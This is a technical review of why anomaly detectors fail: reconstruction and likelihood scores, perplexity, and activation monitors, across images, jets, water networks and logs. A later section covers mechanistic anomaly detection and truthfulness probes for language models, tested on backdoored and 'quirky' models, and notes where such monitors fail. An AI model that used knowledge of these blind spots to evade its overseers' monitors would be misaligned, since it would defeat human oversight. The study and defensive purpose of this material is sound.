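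These ratios probably exaggerate the problem. A real digit has quirks of handwriting that two numbers cannot encode, so even the most ordinary 7 has a substantial loss. An image generated by the decoder has no such detail. The comparison shows that an anomaly can have a lower loss than every normal example, but a photograph of a strange object would have detail of its own, which would raise its loss.

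### How often this happens

Bouman and Heskes searched for their anomalies, and whether they found any depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared in one training epoch (a pass through the data) and came back in the next. Some of the regions were also harmless. One at the edge of the digit 1 contained steeply slanted 1s that most people would accept as normal.

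A successful search shows that missed anomalies exist, but not how common they are. Yamaç and colleagues provide some evidence of how common they are. They rebuilt the same autoencoder and tested it on real digits that were not in its training data. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal, the ROC-AUC was 0.866, which is much better than chance but still far below what most operators would want. The failures were uneven across digits, and in their later models with wider bottlenecks, the error was large for 8 and small for 1. With seven digits as normal and only 1, 3 and 7 as anomalies, the ROC-AUC was about 0.70.

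A rough calculation suggests why some kinds of anomaly leave no residual much more often than others. Suppose PCA compresses 29 pressures to five numbers. A change in a random direction has on average 5/29, or 17%, of its squared length inside the retained subspace, and the other 83% appears in the residual. If faults were random changes, the method would miss few large ones. But a leak or a failing pump acts through the same pipes as normal changes in demand, so its effects probably lie much closer to the retained subspace than a random change would. An attacker who knows the model can deliberately choose a point with no residual.

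Bouman and Heskes recommend that users search their own models for anomalies that are reconstructed well. If the code has only two numbers, searching a grid is enough, and for larger codes they suggest an optimisation method. The search needs no examples of faults and can find a dangerous region, but someone who knows the plant still has to judge whether a real fault could fall there.

### Rival explanations

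Researchers disagree about why reconstructors reproduce anomalies well. One common explanation is the "identity shortcut", in which the network learns to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes how a linear layer could do this, with its weight matrix approaching the identity matrix and its bias approaching zero. The paper also shows a case in which the training loss kept falling while detection got worse. According to *LADMIM* (2024), copying minimizes the reconstruction loss when there is no bottleneck. According to *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), large language models used as reconstructors have the same weakness because they have so many parameters.

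Copying cannot explain the MNIST result, though, because two numbers cannot encode an arbitrary image. Particle physics provides better evidence that a narrow bottleneck is not enough. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained autoencoders on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from collisions that produce top quarks. Each jet was described by eight numbers, and the bottleneck had six. The anomalies were "semivisible" jets, a hypothetical kind in which some particles are dark matter and escape the detector. When the error on normal jets was at its lowest, the ROC-AUC was close to 0.5. Reducing the bottleneck to five, four, three or two numbers made no real difference.

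The ROC-AUC had risen early in training, then fallen back towards 0.5 as the network became more accurate on normal jets. An operator who followed the usual practice of stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have kept a network that could not tell the two kinds of jet apart.

A second explanation is that normal and anomalous data share low-level features. Edges, smooth areas and textures look much the same in all photographs, so a model that has learned to rebuild them can rebuild most things. Bouman and Heskes trace this idea to work on variational autoencoders, whose likelihood scores have similar problems. These models add noise to the codes and keep them close to a standard Gaussian distribution. In an extreme case, a variational autoencoder that Yamaç and colleagues trained on sharp photographs had a squared error almost nine times lower on heavily blurred images than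 on sharp ones. Across seven tests with blur, its ROC-AUC was 0.133, far worse than guessing. Blurring removes the fine detail that this model reconstructs worst.

An autoencoder tends to detect only anomalies that are more complex than its training data, a related effect that the CMS Collaboration calls "complexity bias". The collaboration reports that an autoencoder trained on standard jets can flag semivisible ones, but one trained on semivisible jets cannot flag standard ones. The first claim does not hold for the top-quark jets above, although earlier studies had found that autoencoders can tell semivisible jets from light-quark jets.

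The third explanation is geometric. A reconstructor's possible outputs form a surface in the space of all readings, and an anomaly on or near that surface can have a small residual whether or not the surface contains any normal data nearby. The PCA proof is the simplest case. Yamaç and colleagues analyse what happens when normal data come in several groups. Suppose that a station runs either pump A or pump B, never both, so that normal readings lie on two lines. A linear reconstructor that covers both lines must cover the whole plane through them, including readings with both pumps on. They call this "join blindness" and tested it on a small artificial dataset:

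| Reconstructor | Error on normal data | Error on anomalies | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two code numbers | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| ReLU, two code numbers | 0.24 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Linear, one code number | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.42 |

The last row shows why a smaller bottleneck does not always help. With one code number, the model reconstructs normal data as badly as anomalies. On the handwritten digits, widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised the ROC-AUC from 0.866 to 0.893.

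The geometric explanation is probably the most general of the three. Copying is the case where the surface fills the whole space, and shared features are one reason the surface can extend to data the model was never trained on. But the geometric explanation does not predict which anomalies will lie on the surface, so the other two are more useful for that. Bouman and Heskes also mention a proposal that unfamiliar data produce smaller activations inside the network, which resembles the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues observed.

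### A robot that reads gauges

Shared features should matter most for models with very broad training, and a study of an inspection robot is consistent with that. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used camera videos of gauges in an office and at an industrial site. Their detector had to sort the videos into successful views, known failures such as a partly hidden gauge, and unfamiliar conditions such as glare, shadow or blur. They also tried the system on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot.

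The system encodes each frame with Cosmos, a video encoder and decoder that NVIDIA had already trained and that the researchers left unchanged. Two smaller models, one trained on 14 videos of successes and the other on 14 videos of known failures, predict the code of the next frame from the current one. For each model, the threshold is a percentile of the scores on separate calibration videos. A video counts as unfamiliar if it scores above both thresholds. With the thresholds at the 90th percentile, the share of videos classified correctly was:

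| Score | Unfamiliar | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error in pixels | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Error in predicting the next code | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the code | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| The models' training loss | 85% | 89% | 80% |

Ho and colleagues attribute the weak result for reconstruction error to Cosmos, which was trained to reconstruct video and reconstructs even videos of failures well. Compressing the images more before encoding them, which should make reconstruction harder, raised accuracy on known failures and successes by two or three percentage points but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar videos from 49% to 45%.

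The error in predicting the next code did much better. This may be because the prediction models were trained on only a few videos of one kind, so they could still predict unfamiliar scenes poorly. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the score detected 77% of the unfamiliar videos, but with the threshold at the highest calibration score, it detected none.

The Mahalanobis distance from the average code detected every unfamiliar video at all three thresholds, but Ho and colleagues warn that it tended to overfit the calibration videos. The Mahalanobis figures may also come from a different test set, because 90% of the 45 successes or of the 37 known failures is not a whole number of videos. With 53 unfamiliar videos from two sites, the study is good evidence that pixel error can fail badly but weaker evidence about which alternative is best.

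### Repairs and what they cost

Memory modules are one of the older fixes. The model stores a set of typical normal codes and must build each reconstruction from them, so an anomaly should come out looking normal and leave a large residual. Bouman and Heskes accept that this limits how well the model reconstructs distant points, but object that it also makes reconstruction much worse in general and complicates training. Yamaç and colleagues found only a small benefit in a comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs, with one class at a time treated as normal. A memory autoencoder had an average ROC-AUC of 0.585, against 0.583 for a variational autoencoder and 0.696 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

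Normalised autoencoders change the training objective instead. They treat the reconstruction error E(x) as an energy and assign each point a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), so that well-reconstructed points are probable. Training then minimises

L = (mean of E over the training data) − (mean of E over points sampled from the model)

The second term raises the reconstruction error at points the model reconstructs well but where there are no data. Ordinary training lacks this constraint. Sampling these points takes many small random steps for each weight update.

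In the CMS experiment, this objective was unstable. Once the error on normal jets could fall no further, training reduced the loss by raising the error on the sampled points without limit. A modified loss prevented that, but after about 4,000 epochs the ROC-AUC began to fall while both terms of the loss still looked normal, so the loss could not be used to decide when to stop training. The collaboration solved this by minimising the Wasserstein distance between the training data and the sampled points, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Detection was best when this distance was lowest, and the autoencoder could now distinguish semivisible jets from ordinary ones without having trained on any semivisible jets, even when it had no bottleneck.

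Training is up to ten times slower than for the ordinary normalised autoencoder, although using the trained model takes no extra computation. The number of inputs is a harder problem, because with d inputs the error in estimating the distance from n samples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). At this rate, halving the error would take 256 times as many samples with the eight numbers of a jet, and more than 500 million times as many with 29 pressure gauges. The collaboration suggests an approximation, the sliced Wasserstein distance, that avoids this problem.

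Training on synthetic anomalies is simpler. *Noise & pattern* (2025) argues that shrinking the bottleneck cannot solve the problem because the objective stays the same, and that training on artificially damaged images can, provided that the damage captures the essential aspects of real defects. Yamaç and colleagues corrupt a normal example s to get s̃ and call the model's reconstruction of it ŝ. Their method, Push and Pull, adds this penalty to the usual loss:

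D(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·D(s̃, s) − D(ŝ, s̃))

D is a distance. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean original, and the second pushes it away from the corrupted version by a margin that grows with the amount of corruption.

On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the penalty raised the ROC-AUC only from 0.893 to 0.897. A second autoencoder inside the space of codes, together with masking and a sparsity penalty, brought it to 0.929. Masking alone, another common repair, lowered it to 0.881. The gain was much larger on degraded photographs, where a plain autoencoder averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.504 over 16 tests and the one with Push and Pull averaged 0.929. For rain, which was not among the training corruptions, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.440 to 0.946.

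In exchange, the squared error on clean photographs became about 90 times larger, though it was still small. The method's guarantee also holds only near the corruptions used in training. For the standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set that included anomalies to choose which version of each model to keep. Most plant operators do not have such a set.

For pressure gauges, choosing the corruption would be difficult. Lowering one reading at a time would train a model to detect broken gauges, but not a leak that lowers several readings together. Lowering all of them together would produce readings that also occur on days of high demand, so the model would have to both reproduce those readings as normal and reject them as corrupted.

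The last repair adds a second score for how unusual the code is, without changing the model. Process engineers have long done this with PCA. *Unsupervised High Impedance Fault Detection Using Autoencoder and Principal Component Analysis* (2023) explains that the squared prediction error measures changes that break the normal correlations, while the T² statistic measures how far a reading has moved within the retained subspace. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes the two as complementary and often used together. If the common pressure level at the three gauges normally has a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 1, a fall to 40 at all three leaves no residual but gives a T² of 100.

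Checking only for unusual codes can miss anomalies because, as Bouman and Heskes point out, an anomaly's code can be close to those of normal data. For example, Yamaç and colleagues found that the code of the digit 8 was close to that of a normal 5, so the 8 could be detected only by its reconstruction error. T² also fails when normal data form two groups of similar size, because a point halfway between them lies near the overall mean and gets one of the lowest scores. Estimating the density of the codes avoids this second problem but takes more data.

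Even together, the two scores miss anomalies that resemble normal operation in every respect. When a leak lowers all three pressures from 50 to 48, T² is 4, a value that normal operation exceeds about once in 22 readings if the level is Gaussian. A threshold low enough to catch that leak would cause several false alarms a day.

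## Likelihood and activation scores in image and language models

A generative model estimates a probability density p(x) for a whole input x, called the likelihood of x. Training minimises the average of −log p(x) over normal data. This loss also serves as an alarm score, without a separate residual, and should be high for strange inputs. The squared residual r² is a special case, because −log p equals r²/(2σ²) plus a constant when a predictor's errors are Gaussian with a fixed variance σ².

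A density also seems to rule out a model that simply copies its input. A density must integrate to 1, so a model that raises it in one place must lower it elsewhere. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by the density of normal data gives the best possible ROC-AUC if anomalies occur uniformly over the input space.

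### House numbers that outrank the training data

The best-known evidence against this reasoning comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They used Glow, a normalizing flow. Such a model converts an image x into a list of numbers z of the same size through an invertible function f, and computes

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J|

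where p_z is a simple density, usually a standard Gaussian, and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x.

They trained Glow on one set of images and computed likelihoods for another. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood:

| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
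|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the second row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. SVHN images had the higher likelihoods throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging five separately trained copies made almost no difference. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per pixel value.

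Newer models still have this problem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained a later flow model, ResFlow, on CIFAR-10 and got a ROC-AUC of 0.026 on SVHN. This means that when a random SVHN house number was paired with a random CIFAR-10 image, the house number had the higher likelihood about 97% of the time. Diffusion models show a similar bias. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that ranking generated images by likelihood "heavily prefers simple images with clean backgrounds".

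An operator would need to know what the anomalies look like to decide whether high or low likelihoods should raise an alarm. Reversing the score to raise an alarm on high likelihoods would turn a ROC-AUC of 0.026 into 0.974. But when Kim and Yoon trained ResFlow on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, the ordinary score had a ROC-AUC of 0.997, which reversing would have lowered to 0.003.

### High density without typical samples

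One explanation is that in high dimensions the densest region contains almost no data. Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Its log density at a distance r from the centre is −r²/2 plus a constant, so it is highest at the centre. But for a sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so r is close to √3072, or 55.4, and nearly always between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ (about 10⁶⁶⁷) times higher than at a typical sample, but samples almost never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume.

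*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on FashionMNIST that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tried, but never generated one. The same can happen with residuals. If 29 gauges have independent Gaussian residuals, the reading with the highest density has a residual of exactly zero at every gauge. An engineer who saw this would suspect that software was copying the predictions into the log, but an alarm for low density would not go off.

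Their typicality test therefore raises an alarm when the likelihood is too high as well as when it is too low. For a batch of M inputs, the alarm condition is

|−(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

H is the average of −log p over the training data, and ε comes from repeatedly resampling held-out normal data. For a single input to the Gaussian above, the condition becomes ½|3072 − r²| > ε.

The test flags the centre, where r is 0, but it passes an image with one pixel at 55.4 and the other 3,071 at 0. That image is at the typical distance from the centre, even though one pixel is 55 standard deviations from its mean. More generally, the test cannot detect unfamiliar data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of normal data, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) note in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*.

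### Simple images and narrow distributions

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average likelihood into two parts. If P is the distribution of normal data, Q that of unfamiliar data and p the model, the advantage of normal data is

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model describes a distribution and is zero for a perfect match. H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable a distribution is. A perfect model of normal data makes KL(P‖p) zero, but the whole expression can still be negative if the unfamiliar data are much more predictable than the normal data.

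Suppose that P is a standard Gaussian, the model p matches it exactly, and Q is a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of ½. In each dimension, KL(Q‖p) contributes 0.318 and the difference in entropy contributes −0.693. These add up to −0.375, so the model gives the unfamiliar data from Q a higher average log-likelihood than data from P. For any standard deviation s of Q, the sum is ½(s² − 1), which is negative whenever Q is narrower than P.

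Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) explained the high likelihoods of SVHN's house numbers in much the same way. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Variance cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added noise so faint that it raised the variance of SVHN's pixels only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. SVHN then had a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. Entropy probably explains this better, because faint noise hardly affects an image's variance but makes its smooth areas much harder to predict.

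Lu and colleagues also found that models assign higher density to simpler images within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models and compared each ranking with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel.

Lu and colleagues then retrained three of the models on a single image, the one the original models had given the lowest density. The new rankings still had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the original one for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. iGPT and Glow still gave higher densities to simple images, even though they had learned from one cluttered photograph. For iGPT the preference came from training, since an untrained copy had a correlation of 0.03, while an untrained Glow already had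 0.48. One model, DINOv2, followed the pattern on ImageNet photographs but not on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why the preference is so widespread.

### What a flow learns from neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues describe a mechanism for normalizing flows. A common type of flow consists of layers that divide the pixels into two sets. A small network takes the first set and computes a shift t and a scale s for every pixel in the second, which the layer then transforms:

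y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The log determinant is the sum of the s values, so larger scales raise the likelihood. However, they also make y larger, which lowers p_z unless −t is close to x. The likelihood is therefore high wherever the network can predict the second set of pixels from the first.

If hidden and visible pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours of nearly the same colour, so predicting it takes no knowledge of what the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothing and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. When they hid one half of the image at a time, so that most neighbours were hidden too, later layers still predicted the missing half almost perfectly, because an earlier layer had stored information about it in the visible half.

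Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained the same kind of flow to separate two datasets, and it could, so the failure is not due to a lack of capacity. The ordinary training loss does not determine where a flow puts probability outside the training data, so that depends on the architecture. Narrowing the small networks inside the layers and training the flow on features that describe an image's content instead of on pixels both improved detection.

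### Densities depend on the units

Even a perfect density can rank anomalies differently when the same quantity is recorded on a different scale. Suppose the density of a station's pumping rate is 0.02 at 20 litres per second and 0.01 at 80, so 20 seems more normal. If an engineer records the natural logarithm of the rate instead, the density at each point is multiplied by the rate. It becomes 0.4 at the first point and 0.8 at the second, so 80 now seems more normal, even though the station has not changed.

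Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible change of coordinates will rank the data by density in any chosen order. Another can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution, which defeats the typicality test too. More data or better training would not help, because the proofs assume that the model is already perfect.

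In one of their examples, almost all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a region of colour space a thousand times smaller than the black pixels do, so the two have about the same density. Only the dark grey pixels get a low score, although most people would call the white ones anomalous.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely choose their units to mislead a monitor, but they point out that nobody designed pixel values for anomaly detection, and that cameras and image processing shape those values in ways few users understand. Their result means that the definition of an anomaly as a point where p(x) is small is incomplete until someone has justified the choice of coordinates, though it does not show that density will fail in a particular plant.

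### How the corrections perform

Dividing by a second density solves the problem of units, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the score

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is a background model. Their main application was DNA from bacteria. A model trained on known kinds of bacteria had a ROC-AUC of only 0.626 on new kinds, and its likelihoods depended heavily on how many of the letters in a sequence were G or C. For the background model, they randomly changed some of the letters in the training sequences, typically 10% to 20%. This disrupts the patterns specific to each kind of bacterium but is meant to leave the general statistics in place, so that the ratio cancels them. The catch is that p₀ amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. Ren and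 colleagues suggest tuning the share of changed letters on a small set of unfamiliar examples or on simulated ones.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordinary file compressor as the background model. It subtracts the compressed size of the image from −log p(x), so an image no longer scores well just because it is simple.

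Kim and Yoon tested all these corrections on the same kind of flow. The ROC-AUCs for four of their ten pairs of datasets, with the training data named first, were:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
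| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Every correction helps greatly with the house numbers, the case that made the problem famous, but does worse than the plain likelihood in at least one other case. An operator who doesn't know what the next anomaly will look like has no basis for choosing among the corrections. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, had already found that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain datasets. Lu and colleagues report that a version of Glow corrected for JPEG size still ranked images almost entirely by simplicity, with a correlation of 0.96.

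Kim and Yoon propose adding noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that look less like the training data. A ResNet-152 network pretrained on ImageNet measures this similarity. The method had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.92 on all ten pairs. But it did about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and so did the similarity score alone. Most of the useful information therefore came from the pretrained network, which had learned from a very broad collection of photographs, and little came from the likelihood.

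### Better results on tables

Likelihood detects anomalies much better in tables of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained a simple flow on half the normal rows of each of 47 datasets and tested it on the other half and the anomalies. The flow's average ROC-AUC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and the next best was 0.836. They attribute this to weaker correlations between columns and to fewer dimensions, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns.

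The comparison somewhat overstates every method's performance, because Kim and colleagues used labelled anomalies to choose the settings with the best average ROC-AUC. They also count a dataset as a failure of likelihood only if most other methods clearly do better. On the yeast dataset, the flow had a ROC-AUC below 0.5, but so did most of the other methods, so they did not count it as a failure.

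For a water network, the result is encouraging if the input is one set of readings from 29 gauges. The case for likelihood is much weaker if the input is a full day of readings, because it has 2,784 numbers, nearly as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and neighbouring gauges are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

### Perplexity as an alarm score

A language model assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

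perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity is an average, so a few abnormal words may barely change it in a long text. For example, a 100-token shift report with a perplexity of 10 might record a valve as closed when it should be open. If that one token has a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/10, the perplexity rises only to 10.5. A harmless report with one equally improbable technical term would score the same. If "closed" is common in such reports, the perplexity may hardly change at all, because the model predicts text and has no access to the valve.

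Low perplexity isn't a sign of good text either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several short continuations written by language models. A repetitive one and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed one that used "carrot" in an unusual context had the highest. A faulty logger that keeps repeating one line would look very normal by this measure, like the single-colour images.

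Models can assign some anomalous text a higher likelihood than normal text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models give text written by other language models a lower perplexity than text written by people, so a detector of machine-written text has to treat low perplexity as the warning sign. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that full answers written in two passes under an artificial constraint had 1.15 times the perplexity of ordinary answers for a base Llama model and 1.51 times for a Mistral model. The instruction-tuned versions failed to produce such full answers in one pass. Text that a deployed model would not normally write can therefore have a fairly ordinary perplexity under a closely related model.

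Scoring tokens one at a time avoids the averaging. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025) does this for logs from electronic control units. It flags a token if its perplexity exceeds a threshold or, alternatively, if it is not among the model's k most likely tokens. This probably works better on machine logs than on free text, because logs have a small vocabulary and fewer tokens that are unusual but harmless. Both tests would still miss a message that is wrong but common.

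### Detectors fitted to activations

A network's activations are the numbers its units compute for a given input. A monitor can record them during normal operation and raise an alarm when new activations look different, much as the inspection robot's monitor did with its codes.

Järve and colleagues provide false alarm rates for image classifiers. They took the activations just before the output of a ResNet-18 network and compared two kinds of score, among others. One is based on the distance to the nearest training examples, and the other is the likelihood under a diffusion model trained on the activations. With the threshold set to detect 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images that raised a false alarm was:

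| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 34% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 24% | 34% |
| ImageNet-200 | Similar | 60% | 93% |
| ImageNet-200 | Very different | 27% | 87% |

A score with no information would give 95%, so the likelihood is nearly useless in the third row. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for the 200 classes of ImageNet-200, and a single Gaussian did better there. Even the best figure in the table, 24%, is too high to be practical when anomalies are rare. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, the operator gets about 250 false alarms for each correct one.

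A better density model would not necessarily improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the activations of an ImageNet classifier. It then makes the fit worse by gradually replacing the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, and detection improves at every step.

For language models, this approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as detecting when a model reaches its output through an unusual internal process, without having to understand that process. Researchers have few natural examples, so they mostly test on backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately trained into a model to change its behaviour.

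Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models trained to make systematic errors in particular contexts. They fitted detectors to the models' internal features in a trusted setting, then flagged test inputs whose features differed substantially. Many combinations of features and scoring rules worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs better detectors and evaluation before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones. As with the corrected likelihoods, an operator would need examples of the anomaly to choose a detector that works.

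Probes avoid this difficulty by learning from labelled examples, so they depend on those examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from data such as statements marked true or false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which these probes separated true from false statements best in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, so a model can have the relevant information internally even when its answer is wrong.

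A probe's performance depends on its form and on the model's mode of operation. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.81 for a non-linear probe and 0.77 for the best linear one on Gemma-2-2b-it, with test questions of the same kind as the training questions. New kinds of statement are a harder test. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement is to the model and compares this with how well probes classify it as true or false. Its conclusion, stated in the subtitle, is that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

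A change in how the model works can also weaken a probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations before it starts answering to predict whether the answer will be correct. Under standard decoding, a non-linear probe had little or no advantage over a linear one. With GPT-OSS-20B set to high reasoning effort, the linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.64 and the non-linear probe had 0.76. But when the probes predicted the success rate as a number, high reasoning effort hurt the non-linear probes more than the linear ones. An operator who changes the reasoning setting of a monitored model should therefore retest its probes and may need to replace them.

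## Forecasters and self-updating models that adapt to the anomaly

A predictor's residual can be large when an anomaly begins and small an hour later, even though the anomaly continues. This can happen for two reasons. A forecaster predicts from recent readings, and eventually all of those were recorded during the anomaly. Some models also keep updating their weights after deployment, so they may learn from the anomalous data.

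### Forecasts made from anomalous readings

Suppose a forecaster predicts that each reading will be 0.95 times the previous one, with every reading expressed as a deviation from its normal level. A fault raises the reading by 10, holds it there, and then ends. Without noise, the residuals are:

| Moment | Reading | Forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First reading of the fault | 10 | 0 | 10 |
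| Every later reading of the fault | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| First reading after the fault | 0 | 9.5 | −9.5 |

During the fault, the target has moved by 10 and the prediction by 9.5, which leaves a residual of 0.5. If normal residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 3, the monitor raises an alarm when the fault starts and another when it ends, but none in between.

One alarm at the start may be enough if somebody acts on it. But the gearbox monitor that McKinnon and colleagues describe triggers only on continuous warnings, so a single spike would not set it off. A slowly developing fault doesn't even cause a spike. If the reading rises by 0.1 at each step, it is 10 above normal after 100 steps, but the residual never exceeds 0.6.

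Averaging the residuals recovers some of the signal. The mean of 36 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 1/6, so a constant residual of 0.5 is three standard deviations from zero. If the forecaster multiplies by 0.99 instead of 0.95, the constant residual is only 0.1, and reaching three standard deviations takes 900 readings.

A model that always predicts the normal level doesn't have this problem, because its residual stays at 10 throughout the fault. However, its residuals are also larger during normal operation. If the forecaster describes normal operation correctly, the readings have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the fault is only 3.1 standard deviations from normal for the constant model, compared with 10 for the forecaster's first residual. The constant model is therefore worse than the forecaster at detecting that a fault has started, but better at detecting that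 it is continuing.

### Foundation models as detectors

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on series from many fields. It can forecast a new series without further training ("zero-shot"), so operators could use one without training a separate model for every plant. But the model's only information about what is normal for a particular plant is then the readings in its input window.

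*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested the forecasting model TimesFM on SWaT, a 51-channel dataset from a water-treatment plant with seven days of normal operation and four days with anomalies. TimesFM forecast the next 32 readings of each channel from the previous 100. The total error across channels was low in normal operation, spiked at the start and end of an anomaly, and fell to nearly zero in between. Once the input window lay entirely inside the anomaly, TimesFM forecast the anomalous readings about as well as normal ones.

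They measured detection with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged readings that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous readings that the monitor flags). They report an F1 close to zero for the forecasting errors, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that they chose the threshold to maximise F1 on the test data. About 12% of the test readings are anomalous, so flagging every reading would already score 0.22. Lan, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection*, got 0.228 for TimesFM on the same dataset, which is more plausible but hardly better than flagging everything.

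Uray and colleagues also used TimesFM's embeddings (its internal features) as input to an isolation forest, which scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest. This reached an F1 of 0.480, compared with 0.833 for PCA reconstruction error and 0.782 for the length of the vector of readings. They attribute the gap to PCA's fixed subspace, which is fitted to the whole training period. A persistent anomaly therefore stays outside the subspace for as long as it lasts, whereas TimesFM adapts to each new window.

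The study covers an old version (1.2.0) of one model and reports scores on one benchmark, with one kind of detector for the embeddings. The researchers did not fine-tune the model, and it forecast each channel separately. A longer window might also help, because a short anomaly would then make up less of the input.

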